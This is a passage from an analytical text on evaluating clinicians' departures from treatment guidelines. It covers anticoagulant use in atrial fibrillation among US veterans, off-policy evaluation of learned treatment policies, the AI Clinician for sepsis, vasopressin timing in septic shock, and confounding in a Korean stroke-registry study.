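Fitch and colleagues recognised that no list of scenarios would cover every patient. They proposed letting doctors depart from a panel's recommendation if they typed a reason into a text box. The reasons would go to a central website, where analysts could add frequent ones to the list as new options and respond directly to mistaken ones. Over time, this could fill many of the gaps the panel had left. But a reason that applies to one patient in ten thousand would never be frequent enough to add, so someone would still have to judge it individually. A frequent reason can also be a poor one, such as "repeated falls", which would have been added to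 the list quickly.

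## Withheld anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation

Trial data offer a more direct check than the opinions of peer reviewers and expert panels, because they show how much a treatment helped different kinds of patient. A researcher can then ask whether the patients whose doctors ignored the guideline were the ones with little to gain. Jason Abaluck, Leila Agha, David Chan, Daniel Singer and Diana Zhu did this for anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation, the condition of the 82-year-old woman whose doctor wrote "repeated falls". In papers circulated between 2020 and 2022, they concluded that most departures from the guideline were unjustified. But in 2025 they reexamined almost the same decisions and reported that following the guideline strictly might be worse than choosing patients for treatment at random.

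### The score and the doctors who departed from it

People with atrial fibrillation have about a 5% chance of a stroke each year if untreated. Warfarin, the standard anticoagulant at the time, cut that risk by about two-thirds in early trials but more than doubled the risk of major bleeding. The CHADS2 score, published in 2001, was meant to help doctors decide who should take it. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. American guidelines from 2006 onwards recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two or more points, aspirin for those with none, and either for those with one.

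CHADS2 is the predecessor of the CHA2DS2-VASc score that doctors use now. The 82-year-old woman gets two CHADS2 points, one for her age and one for her blood pressure, so the older guideline would also have recommended the anticoagulant. CHADS2 predicts strokes in untreated patients, but it doesn't estimate how much the drug would help or how likely the drug is to cause bleeding.

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients and nearly 5,800 doctors in the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They searched clinical notes for the letters "chads" to find out when each doctor started using the score. By 2013 almost 70% of the doctors had mentioned the score.

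Before they first mentioned the score, doctors prescribed an anticoagulant to about half their patients, almost regardless of what the score was. Afterwards, the prescribing rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with a score of zero or one and rose by only 1.6 percentage points for the rest. Doctors who had mentioned the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases. Some of these may not be real deviations, because the paper groups scores of zero and one together, and the guideline allowed either treatment for a score of one. But even among patients for whom the guideline clearly recommended an anticoagulant, fewer than 55% got one.

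### Estimating who would benefit

To judge these decisions, the team needed to know how much each patient would benefit from an anticoagulant. They applied a *causal forest* to data on about 4,700 patients from eight randomised trials of anticoagulants. This machine-learning method repeatedly divides patients into small groups with similar characteristics, looking for divisions that separate people who benefit a lot from people who benefit little. It then compares treated with untreated patients within each group.

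A method like this can easily pick up chance patterns, so the team tested whether estimates from seven trials could predict the results of the eighth. They summarised the test in a coefficient that would be 1 if the predicted differences in benefit appeared in full and 0 if they didn't appear at all. For strokes it was 0.52, with a standard error of 0.13. The differences were real but only about half as large as predicted, so the team shrank their estimates accordingly. When they applied the results to the veterans, the drug's estimated effect ranged from 3 fewer strokes a year per 100 patients at the 10th percentile to 6 fewer at the 90th. CHADS2 accounted for about half of this variation, which left doctors some room to do better than the score.

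The same test for bleeding gave a coefficient of −0.37, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team therefore assumed that the drug raised everyone's yearly risk of a bleed by the same amount, just under 2 percentage points.

On these estimates, giving the drug to 10,000 of the veterans for a year would prevent 409 strokes and cause 187 bleeds. Their doctors gave it to 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of the preventable strokes, about the same share as if they had chosen that many patients at random.

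### The case against the doctors

It doesn't follow immediately that the departures were unjustified. Abaluck and colleagues name two premises that the conclusion needs.

One assumption is that effects estimated in the trials carry over to the veterans. The team had already shown that the trials could partly predict one another, and they made three further checks. First, for each characteristic they examined, the veterans' average lay between the lowest and highest averages in the trials. Second, they estimated the drug's effect directly from the veterans' records, adjusting for recorded differences between treated and untreated patients, and these estimates correlated with those from the trials at 0.62. Third, untreated veterans who stood to gain most from the drug went on to have far more strokes than other untreated veterans.

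The three checks are weaker than they sound, and none of them concerned bleeding. The average veteran can resemble the average patient in some trial even if the trials excluded the people most likely to bleed. A high stroke rate among untreated patients shows that they were in danger, but not that the drug would have helped them. The estimates from the veterans' records also suggested that, on average, anticoagulants slightly *increased* strokes. The team attributed this to doctors treating the patients at higher risk. This is confounding by indication again, and it shows how far off such estimates can be even after adjustment.

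Using the result today also requires that the premise still holds. Nearly all the treated veterans took warfarin. The newer anticoagulants, now common, prevent strokes about as well and may cause fewer bleeds, so a doctor who withholds one today has a somewhat weaker justification than a doctor who withheld warfarin in 2008.

The other premise is that doctors know nothing relevant that is missing from the trial data. A doctor who claims an exception disputes this. For example, the trials didn't record how often people fell, so the causal forest could not have found that falls matter.

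The team tested this premise in two ways. First, they used the veterans' records to work out which kinds of patient doctors tended to treat, and looked up the same kinds of patient in the trials. If doctors had noticed something the algorithm had missed, these patients should have benefited more than it predicted, but they did not. Second, the team added details that the trials lacked but that doctors often give as reasons for withholding the drug. Some related to falls (such as dizziness, muscle weakness, old fractures, head injuries and Parkinson's disease) and others to bleeding (such as liver disease, kidney failure, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeds). Together, these details explained very little of who got the drug.

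That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that doctors were systematically withholding anticoagulants to protect patients who fall. But both tests rely on what someone had entered in a database, and Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the second provides little information about characteristics missing from the records. An unexplained decision could be arbitrary or have a good reason that nobody coded. The Cardio-HIT reviewers found such reasons by reading full records, but nobody read the veterans' charts that way.

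Other research cited in the paper makes honest error more plausible. In one survey, doctors' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times too high. In another study, 93% of patients who were offered warfarin agreed to take it, so refusals probably don't explain why half the veterans didn't get it.

If the second premise is false and doctors did have good private reasons, the team's estimate of how well doctors performed is too low, and the gap between doctors and the guideline is smaller than it looks or might disappear. The comparison between the guideline and random treatment would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what doctors know. That comparison assumes that everyone's bleeding risk rises by the same amount, which the paper states but doesn't list among its two key premises.

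### What the 47%, 24% and 22% measure

According to the abstracts of successive versions, better adherence would prevent 47%, then 24%, then 22% more strokes. Each figure is the gain from following a hypothetical better rule that the team built from its own estimates, though a reader could easily take it for the gain from following the existing guideline.

The paper began in July 2020 as *Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine*. The team retitled it in October 2020 without changing the figures, then revised the figures in July 2021 and again in November 2022. The table shows how many more strokes each rule would prevent than the doctors' actual decisions did, for the same number of bleeds.

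| Version | Highest CHADS2 scores first | Largest estimated stroke benefit first | Most strokes prevented per bleed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and October 2020 | 13% | 38% | 47% |
| July 2021 | 18% | 24% | not given |
| November 2022 | 14% | 22% | not given |

The 47% came from a rule that favoured patients for whom the drug prevented many strokes and caused few bleeds, so the rule needed an estimate of how bleeding harm differs between patients. By 2021 the team had concluded that the trials couldn't reliably provide one, so they dropped that column. The middle column probably fell from 38% to 24% because the team also began shrinking their estimates in 2021 to allow for chance patterns.

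The gain from the existing score varied much less, between 13% and 18%. In the 2022 version, doctors prevented about 202 strokes a year per 10,000 patients. They could have prevented about 230 by treating the same number of people in order of their scores, and about 247 by following the better rule. Treating people in order of their scores differs slightly from the written guideline, which would give the drug to everyone with two points or more, however many that is. Making every doctor aware of the score, without making them follow it, would have increased the number of strokes prevented per bleed by only about 1%.

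The underlying estimates changed more between versions than these figures did. CHADS2 accounted for 25% of the variation in stroke benefit in the 2020 versions, 67% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, all from the same eight trials. This matters for exception claims because a careful doctor has far more opportunities to improve on the score if it captures a quarter of the differences between patients than if it captures two-thirds. Anyone citing the paper should also check which version they have. As of January 2026, its page at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the working papers, still carried the abstract with the 24%.

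### The 2025 revision

The team's later work no longer assumes that the drug causes the same bleeding harm in everyone. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues set out the new analysis, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, in conference slides from February 2025, and Chan summarised it in a seminar abstract. No full paper seems to have followed, so few details of the method are available and the results are provisional.

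Chan points out that the trials were not designed to show which patients the drug causes to bleed. Trial participants also had a lower average risk of bleeding without treatment, 2.7% compared with the team's estimate of 5.0% for the veterans. The veterans who stood to gain most in stroke prevention also tended to have the highest bleeding risk, with a correlation of about 0.4, as expected given that old age and illness raise the risk of both stroke and bleeding.

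Whether this matters depends on how the drug causes harm, and the slides present two scenarios. In scenario A, the extra bleeding from the drug is unrelated to how much the patient benefits. In scenario B, it is proportional to the patient's bleeding risk without the drug, as it would be if the drug multiplied everyone's risk by the same factor. The average harm is the same in both scenarios. The table applies them to two invented kinds of patient, using the 2022 figure of about 1.9 bleeds per 100 people treated and an average bleeding risk of 5%.

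| Per 100 people treated for a year | High stroke risk | Low stroke risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeding risk without the drug | 10% | 2.5% |
| Bleeds caused in scenario A | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Strokes prevented per bleed in A | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Bleeds caused in scenario B | 3.8 | 0.95 |
| Strokes prevented per bleed in B | 1.6 | 3.2 |

In scenario A, patients at high risk of stroke should get the anticoagulant first, as CHADS2 implies. In scenario B, treating them first prevents only half as many strokes for each bleed as starting with the other patients.

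The assessment of the veterans' doctors reverses in the same way. The team simulated doctors using a statistical model of how the real ones responded to stroke benefit and bleeding risk. None of the simulated doctors does better than CHADS2 in scenario A, but more than 90% do in scenario B. The model suggests that the real doctors did weigh stroke benefit against bleeding risk. Their reluctance to treat patients with high scores, which looked in the 2022 paper like a failure to direct the drug to those who needed it, could in the 2025 analysis be a sensible response to bleeding risk.

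However, the 90% figure is stronger evidence against strict adherence than it is evidence that doctors are good at spotting exceptions. In scenario B, CHADS2 can do worse than choosing patients at random, so a doctor could beat it without any skill in choosing patients.

It also doesn't show that withholding the drug was right for any particular kind of patient. The comparison is about whom to treat first when a fixed amount of bleeding is acceptable. Even in scenario B, treating 100 people at high risk of stroke prevents 6 strokes and causes 3.8 bleeds. Both they and the people at low risk are better off with the drug unless a bleed is more than 1.6 times as bad as a stroke. So a doctor could rank patients better than CHADS2 does and still be wrong to leave half of them untreated.

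If the harm from anticoagulants rises in proportion to bleeding risk, it should also be higher on average among veterans than among the trial patients, whose bleeding risk was about half as high. Treating 10,000 veterans might then cause about 350 bleeds instead of 187, not far below the 409 strokes it would prevent. For many patients the choice would be close and would depend on how much worse they think a stroke is than a bleed.

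### Which scenario is closer to the truth

The trials can't show which scenario is correct. The slides estimate the slope relating the drug's bleeding harm in each trial to the bleeding rate in that trial's untreated patients. The slope would be zero under scenario A and, with the figures above, about 0.4 under scenario B. The estimate was 0.30 with a standard error of 0.42, which is compatible with either.

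Another analysis used the veterans' records to predict bleeding risk for patients in the trials. Among patients on the drug, those with a higher predicted risk bled more (coefficient 1.24, standard error 0.38). Among untreated patients, predicted risk made no difference (−0.08, standard error 0.25). This makes the whole result hard to trust, because good predictions should have worked for untreated patients too. If the result is right, it favours scenario B, because the drug did more harm in riskier patients. The slides present it only as an illustration of how difficult the problem is.

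Scenario B still seems more plausible. In the 2022 paper, the estimated benefit was roughly proportional to stroke risk, and it would be odd if the harm were unrelated to bleeding risk. The truth could easily lie between the two scenarios, in which case only some doctors would do better than the score.

### A rule for the worst case

Because nobody knows which of the two scenarios is right, Abaluck and colleagues propose a *maxmin* rule. The rule takes the result of each method of choosing patients in whichever scenario is worse for that method, and picks the method with the best of these results.

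In the slides, each rule is scored by counting a stroke as one unit of harm and a bleed as β units. The value of treating a patient is the reduction in stroke risk minus β times the increase in bleeding risk. In scenario A, the best rule is to treat everyone whose reduction in stroke risk exceeds β times the average increase in bleeding risk. In scenario B, the reduction has to exceed β times an increase that grows with the patient's own bleeding risk.

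According to the slides, the maxmin rule always selects patients for the drug whose average bleeding risk equals that of all patients. If a rule treats 5,000 people without considering bleeding risk, and their average risk is 6% instead of 5%, the drug causes about 94 bleeds in scenario A and a fifth more, or about 112, in scenario B. Replacing a few of the riskiest patients with safer ones who have nearly as much to gain improves the worse case, B, by reducing its bleeds. Such swaps keep helping until the average risk of the treated patients reaches 5%, where the number of bleeds is the same in both scenarios. Below 5%, A is the worse case, and each further swap reduces stroke prevention without reducing the bleeds in A.

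The patients who would benefit most from anticoagulants also tend to have higher bleeding risks, so a doctor can't rank patients only by how much the drug would reduce their stroke risk.

Chan says the rule may do significantly better than doctors' current decisions. It is a cautious compromise, but it protects only against the two scenarios on the slides. If the drug's harm rises more steeply than bleeding risk, the real worst case is worse than the one the rule guards against.

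The team also ranked patients by how likely doctors in general would be to treat them, which they call the "wisdom of the crowd". By the same worst-case standard, this did better than strictly following the known guidelines. According to the slides, nobody has yet shown that it would improve outcomes. It would also repeat any mistake most doctors share, such as an exaggerated fear of brain bleeds.

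Guidance still bases the decision to prescribe an anticoagulant on stroke risk. A 2026 guide from Anticoagulation Forum, a professional organisation, keeps the threshold at a 2% yearly stroke risk and recommends using bleeding scores to find risks that clinicians can remove or reduce. That is good advice when a patient's bleeding risk has a treatable cause, but it doesn't help much when the risk comes from old age.

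### Comparing doctors with different habits

Researchers can avoid extrapolating from trials if they find a natural experiment in the patient records. Some doctors prescribe a drug much more readily than others, and patients often see whichever doctor is free. If chance decides which doctor a patient sees, it also partly decides whether the patient gets the drug.

*Learning, Rules, and Discretion* (2016), a conference abstract about anticoagulants in the same veterans' system, describes a plan to do this. Suppose one doctor at a clinic gives an anticoagulant to 70% of patients and a colleague gives it to 30%. If the first doctor's patients have 1.6 fewer strokes per 100, and the only relevant difference is that 40 more in every 100 got the drug, it must have prevented 1.6 strokes among those 40. That is a benefit of 4 percentage points, estimated from the clinic's own patients.

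This replaces the premise about trials with three others. Which doctor a patient sees has to be a matter of chance, and it isn't if receptionists send frail patients to the more cautious doctor. The doctors also have to differ only in how readily they prescribe this drug. If the first doctor is also better at controlling blood pressure, the calculation counts strokes prevented by blood pressure treatment as strokes prevented by the anticoagulant.

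The last assumption is that the doctors would rank patients in the same order, so that everyone the cautious doctor treats would also have got the drug from the other one. Suppose instead that, in every 100 patients, the first doctor treats 50 whom the second would not, and the second treats 10 whom the first would not, so the difference is still 40. If the drug lowers stroke risk by 3 points in the 50 and by 6 points in the 10, the first doctor's patients have 1.5 fewer strokes in the larger group and 0.6 more in the smaller one. Dividing the net difference of 0.9 strokes by 40% gives an estimated benefit of 2.25 points, which is smaller than the true benefit in either group.

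This assumption is especially awkward for studying exceptions. The method works best when doctors differ only in how cautious they are. But a doctor who is good at recognising exceptions, which is the skill an exception claim is supposed to demonstrate, will disagree with colleagues about *which* patients need the drug as well as how many.

The later papers used trials instead, and Abaluck and colleagues give this problem as one of their reasons. Another is that hospital records are unreliable for dating strokes. When the team checked charts at one veterans' hospital, 40% of the patients whose diagnosis codes indicated a current stroke had only had one in the past. A trial avoids such errors because its staff look for new strokes as they happen.

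Economists have also studied discretion in mental health care. The paper cites a 2020 study by Currie and MacLeod as evidence that doctors treating depression allocate care inefficiently. Cuddy and Currie (2026), in *Rules versus Discretion*, used insurance claims to follow American adolescents for two years after their first treatment for mental illness. They sorted treatments into those that fit the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, those that fit only the looser guidelines of professional societies, and those that fit no guideline. In the working paper, *Rules vs. Discretion*, they report that treatment outside every guideline increased self-harm, emergency visits and costs. The three-way split is useful because a reviewer who treated all departures from the FDA's rules alike would group treatments that some professional society recommends with treatments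 that none does.

### What these estimates can label

All of these methods evaluate decisions in groups. The 2022 claim that most departures were unjustified means that the doctors' choices as a whole did not follow the measurable differences in benefit. It doesn't identify which departures were justified. Even if doctors chose almost at random, many of the patients they left untreated would, by luck, have been the ones with least to gain.

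The estimates can't single out individual doctors either. A researcher would need roughly 2,500 patients per doctor to have a good chance of detecting the difference of 1.6 strokes per 100 between the two doctors in the example. The veterans' data contain an average of about 20 newly diagnosed patients per doctor.

A developer could still use the estimates to decide which kinds of claimed exception to question. If an AI agent often withholds anticoagulants from patients with high stroke risk and ordinary bleeding risk, both of the team's analyses suggest that something is wrong. For patients with high risks of both, whether to label the deviation justified depends on which scenario the developer believes. A developer who had penalised every such deviation because of the 2022 paper would have had to reconsider in 2025, even though the patients had not changed.

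The causal forest would base its estimate for the 82-year-old woman on her age, blood pressure and other recorded characteristics. Another woman with the same record would get the same estimate, and so the same label, even if her doctor had examined her carefully and withheld the drug for a reason that the database has no field for.

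## Estimating treatment policies from records in sepsis and stroke

The anticoagulant studies could draw on eight randomised trials, and each patient faced essentially one decision. In intensive care, doctors may adjust a patient's fluids and drugs every hour for days, and no trial could test every sequence of adjustments. But hospitals keep detailed records of treatments and outcomes, which researchers have used to estimate how patients would have fared under other treatment rules. These rules often differ from guidelines, so a favourable estimate can seem to justify a deviation.

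### Judging one policy from records of another

A *policy* is a rule for choosing treatments from what is known about a patient. A guideline is a policy, and so are the habits of a group of doctors, which researchers describe by giving each treatment a probability. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well a different policy would perform.

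The simplest method uses only patients who happened to get what the new policy would have chosen, and gives everyone else a weight of zero. Suppose the policy always picks an action that doctors chose for 20% of similar patients. One patient in five matches, so each match represents five patients and gets a weight of 5. If the policy makes three such decisions in a row, only 0.8% of patients match all three, and each gets a weight of 125.

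Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, give the general formula. For a patient with *T* decisions, the *importance weight* is

*w* = [*p*(*a*₁ | *h*₁) / *d*(*a*₁ | *h*₁)] × … × [*p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) / *d*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)], with the last term at *t* = *T*.

Here *a* is the treatment the patient got at each decision and *h* is the patient's history up to then. The new policy would have chosen that treatment with probability *p*, and the doctors chose it with probability *d*. If the reward comes at the end (for example, 1 for survival and 0 for death), the policy's estimated value is the average of each patient's weight times their reward. *Weighted importance sampling* divides the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

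When weights are large, a few patients determine the result. The *effective sample size* measures this by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of 200 after one decision and 8 after three. Hourly decisions are even harder to evaluate, because even if doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time, only 8% of patients will match it for a full day.

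*Fitted Q-evaluation* uses every patient, including those whose treatment didn't match the new policy. It starts from the last decision and fits a model that predicts the reward from the patient's condition and treatment. The model then predicts what each patient's reward would have been if the last decision had followed the new policy. These predictions serve as the outcomes for the decision before it, and the researcher repeats the process back to the first decision. The average prediction for the first decision is the policy's estimated value. This estimate depends on the models being accurate, including about treatments that doctors rarely gave.

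### What the records must contain

Both methods assume that, for each kind of patient, doctors sometimes gave every treatment the policy might choose. If no doctor ever withheld fluids from patients in deep shock, the formula divides by zero and the fitted model's estimate is only a guess. Records therefore can't support a novel exception, however good the reasoning behind it.

They also assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This is doubtful when a doctor claims an exception, because the doctor has often noticed something that isn't in the database, such as frailty, which may have made bypass surgery look better than it was in Hemingway's study.

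Simplifying the records for research can also lose information. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that a policy's value can be recovered in general only if all patients whose simplified records are identical would have had the same weights. Suppose doctors gave an anticoagulant to 70% of patients who had never had a brain bleed and 10% of those who had, and the research database leaves out earlier bleeds. To evaluate a policy of treating everyone, researchers should give treated patients a weight of about 1.4 if they had never had a bleed and 10 if they had, but the database doesn't show which patients are which. Adding more patients would not help if their records also left out earlier bleeds.

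An AI agent may have less information than the doctors did, for instance because its developer bars it from using a patient's social circumstances. Kim and colleagues show that researchers can still evaluate such an agent, provided they use everything the doctors knew when calculating the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment. Deleting the barred variables from the data before the evaluation generally gives the wrong answer if those variables affected both treatment and outcome.

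### The AI Clinician

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive care records how to recommend fluids and vasopressors. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns which actions lead to the most reward.

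The results attracted a lot of attention. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites an estimate that models like this could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. If that were right, using two familiar treatments more consistently and promptly would prevent about three in five deaths. An effect that large should have made readers suspicious, particularly because the AI Clinician's claimed survival gains were estimated by weighted importance sampling, without treating any patients.

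Some of the scrutiny came from the system's own creators. Komorowski and two colleagues who worked on the AI Clinician were among the authors when Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, took up the problem of judging such policies from records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, later published further details of their method. The same year, Jeter and colleagues put their doubts into the title of a critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*

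*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis, then discusses the critique by Gottesman and colleagues. Differences between patients that severity scores miss could produce such advice. Nearly all of the sickest patients get high doses, and many die. The few who get low doses may be less ill than their scores suggest, so more of them survive. A model that uses only the scores to measure illness will then favor low doses.

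Results also depend on how researchers divide time. Nurses and machines take measurements at irregular intervals, and researchers usually group them into blocks of, say, four hours. If they pair the average blood pressure in a block with the drug dose in the same block, the average partly reflects the drug's effect. The model then treats an effect of the decision as something the doctor knew beforehand. *Off by a beat*, a 2025 workshop paper, is about this misalignment of time steps in reinforcement learning for healthcare. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours and found that the results varied with block length.

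Off-policy evaluation may not detect this problem. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial from 2026, found that policies trained on regular blocks of time adapted poorly when decisions came at unpredictable times. Standard evaluation missed this weakness when researchers had divided the test records into the same blocks. A hospital could therefore start a clinical trial based on an evaluation with the same flaw as the policy's training.

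### When to start vasopressin

A more careful study addresses a narrower question about treating *septic shock*, in which patients have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give these patients the vasopressor norepinephrine, and can add a second drug, vasopressin, if that isn't enough. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that guidelines recommend adding vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

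Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to look for a better rule for when to start vasopressin. They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, treating each hour, for up to 120 hours, as a decision about whether to start the drug. They tested it on another 628 patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. For the patients at the other hospitals, the rule differed a good deal from what doctors had done.

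| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ failure score (0–24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

The rule's median dose of 0.20 is below the guideline's threshold, so more than half of the starts it recommends would come earlier than the guideline advises. An agent that followed the rule would be claiming an exception for each of those early starts.

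Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital than patients whose treatment differed from it (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). At that ratio, if 43% of the second group died, about 38% of the first group did. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients that changed from hour to hour, and the result was consistent across the three outside datasets. Doctors gave vasopressin to 48% of patients in one dataset and 20% in another, so similar patients probably did get different treatment, which makes the comparison more credible.

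The gap of five percentage points could still come from factors missing from the data, such as the source of the infection, the microbes involved and how soon doctors removed the source, for example by draining an abscess. A doctor might reasonably delay vasopressin if a surgeon is about to remove the source. Doctors may also stop adding drugs when a patient is clearly dying, which would make it look as if leaving out vasopressin had caused the death.

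One of the study's checks for this was the *E-value*, the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain a result. The standard formula is *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1)), where *RR* is the observed risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For 43% against 38%, *RR* is 1.13 and the E-value is about 1.5. A factor that made death 1.5 times as likely, and was 1.5 times as common among patients whose care differed from the rule, could account for the whole difference, and such a factor is plausible in intensive care.

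The researchers also tested an outcome that no treatment should affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. Any apparent effect would indicate a fault in the method. But this test can't detect confounding by severity of illness, the most worrying kind, because severity doesn't affect which block a death falls in either. A second, more useful test applied the same analysis to an arbitrary rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. This could show whether treatment that matches almost any rule is associated with survival.

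Randomised trials give some reason to doubt the learned rule's estimated benefit. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, quotes a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin-type drugs, considers the rule's estimated benefit larger than expected, and advises caution. However, the rule's estimate of 0.81 is an odds ratio. As a risk ratio it would be about 0.88, just inside the trials' interval, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The trials also tested the drug and not this rule for timing it, and the drug could do more good when well timed than it does on average.

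The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses another observational study from 2025 and argues instead that outcomes depend more on the severity of shock than on any time cut-off. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study covered in that article doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

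A trial can settle the main question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switches, in random order, between adding vasopressin when the dose reaches 0.1 on the scale above and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the low threshold saves lives, that result will support early vasopressin as a general strategy. But doctors will remain free to depart from either strategy for individual patients, and the trial won't test whether those departures were justified.

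### A stroke policy whose benefit disappeared

The main danger in the vasopressin study was a factor missing from the records. A preprint from August 2026 describes an apparent benefit that seems to have come from how severe each patient's stroke had been, which was recorded.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a registry of stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after a guideline update in 2018, all with ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks blood flow to the brain. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs to prevent another clot, once soon after admission and again at discharge. Doctors had used these options very unevenly, giving 58.9% of patients two antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood cells from clumping, but only 2.5% an anticoagulant alone.

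With importance weights, the effective sample size was 0.21%, or about 94 of 44,894 patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation instead. The reward was based mainly on each patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which rates disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). Rhee divided the score by 6 and made it negative, so each one-point drop in disability raised the reward by about 0.167. The standard reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

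| Outcome and reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months, standard reward | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| 3 months, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| 3 months, baseline prognosis removed from the final reward | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| 3 months, removed from the final reward and the penalty | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
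| 1 year, standard reward | 0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
| 1 year, baseline prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

The largest three-month gain, 0.0101, is small, roughly equivalent to one patient in 17 improving by a single point. But its p-value was 0.0002, so a researcher could easily have published it as evidence that the policy beats doctors.

#### How severity gets into the reward

Rhee trained a separate model to predict the disability score from what was known about patients before treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation between patients. A reward based on this score therefore depends much more on how bad the stroke was than on any choice of drug.

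Suppose two drugs, A and B, have no effect. Patients with mild strokes average a reward of −0.2 and those with severe strokes average −0.7. Doctors give A to 80 mild and 20 severe patients, and B to 20 mild and 80 severe ones. Patients on A then average −0.30, and patients on B average −0.60. An evaluation that didn't adjust for severity would predict an average of −0.30 if everyone got A, compared with −0.45 under the doctors' actual choices, a gain of 0.15 from a drug that has no effect. Adjusting for 95% of the difference in severity would still leave an apparent gain of 0.0075, which is about the size of Rhee's first estimate.

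To test for this, Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted disability score from the actual one. In the example, the average reward would then be zero for both mild and severe strokes, and A's advantage would disappear. A patient with a severe stroke who does better than expected now gets a higher reward than one with a mild stroke who does worse than expected.

If an evaluation adjusted perfectly for severity, this subtraction would change the value of every policy by the same amount, because each policy is evaluated on the same patients. The differences between policies would stay the same. The fall in the estimated gain is therefore a sign that the evaluation had given the policy credit for treating milder strokes. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*. One could also call it incomplete adjustment for severity, which would attribute the problem to the fitted models as much as to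 the reward.

The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was high, at 18.37, but it didn't reveal the problem. E-values measure how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result, and severity was recorded. Rhee's version is also unusual because it is calculated from the gain divided by its standard error, so with enough patients even a trivial gain would have a high E-value.

#### How far to trust the correction

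Rhee is the preprint's only author and works for JLK, a South Korean company. The study covers one registry, and its data aren't public, so other researchers can't easily check it. The result is unfavorable to medical AI, which may make commercial bias less likely, but it still needs to be replicated.

The table's three-month comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing baseline prognosis from the standard reward, because Rhee also removed the extra penalty for death and the bonus for recovery. That may account for some of the drop from 0.0069 to 0.0033. The correction was also unstable. With the early penalty in place, correcting only the final reward changed the gain from 0.0101 to −0.0065, which made the policy look worse than the doctors. Correcting the penalty as well raised it to 0.0025. The one-year comparison is more convincing, because the two final rewards differ only in whether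 they allow for each patient's prognosis, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. All of the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they come from 15 evaluations on overlapping sets of patients.

Subtracting the predicted outcome can also remove some real benefit. If doctors reliably give the better drug to a certain kind of patient, the prediction for those patients already includes the drug's effect. Rhee estimates that this could remove up to 27% of a true effect. Allowing for that would raise 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 3% of one point on the disability scale.

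The policy may have had little room to improve on these doctors. More than 80% of the registry's patients with atrial fibrillation were getting an anticoagulant, compared with only about half of the American veterans. A learned policy might do better in a hospital with worse treatment practices.

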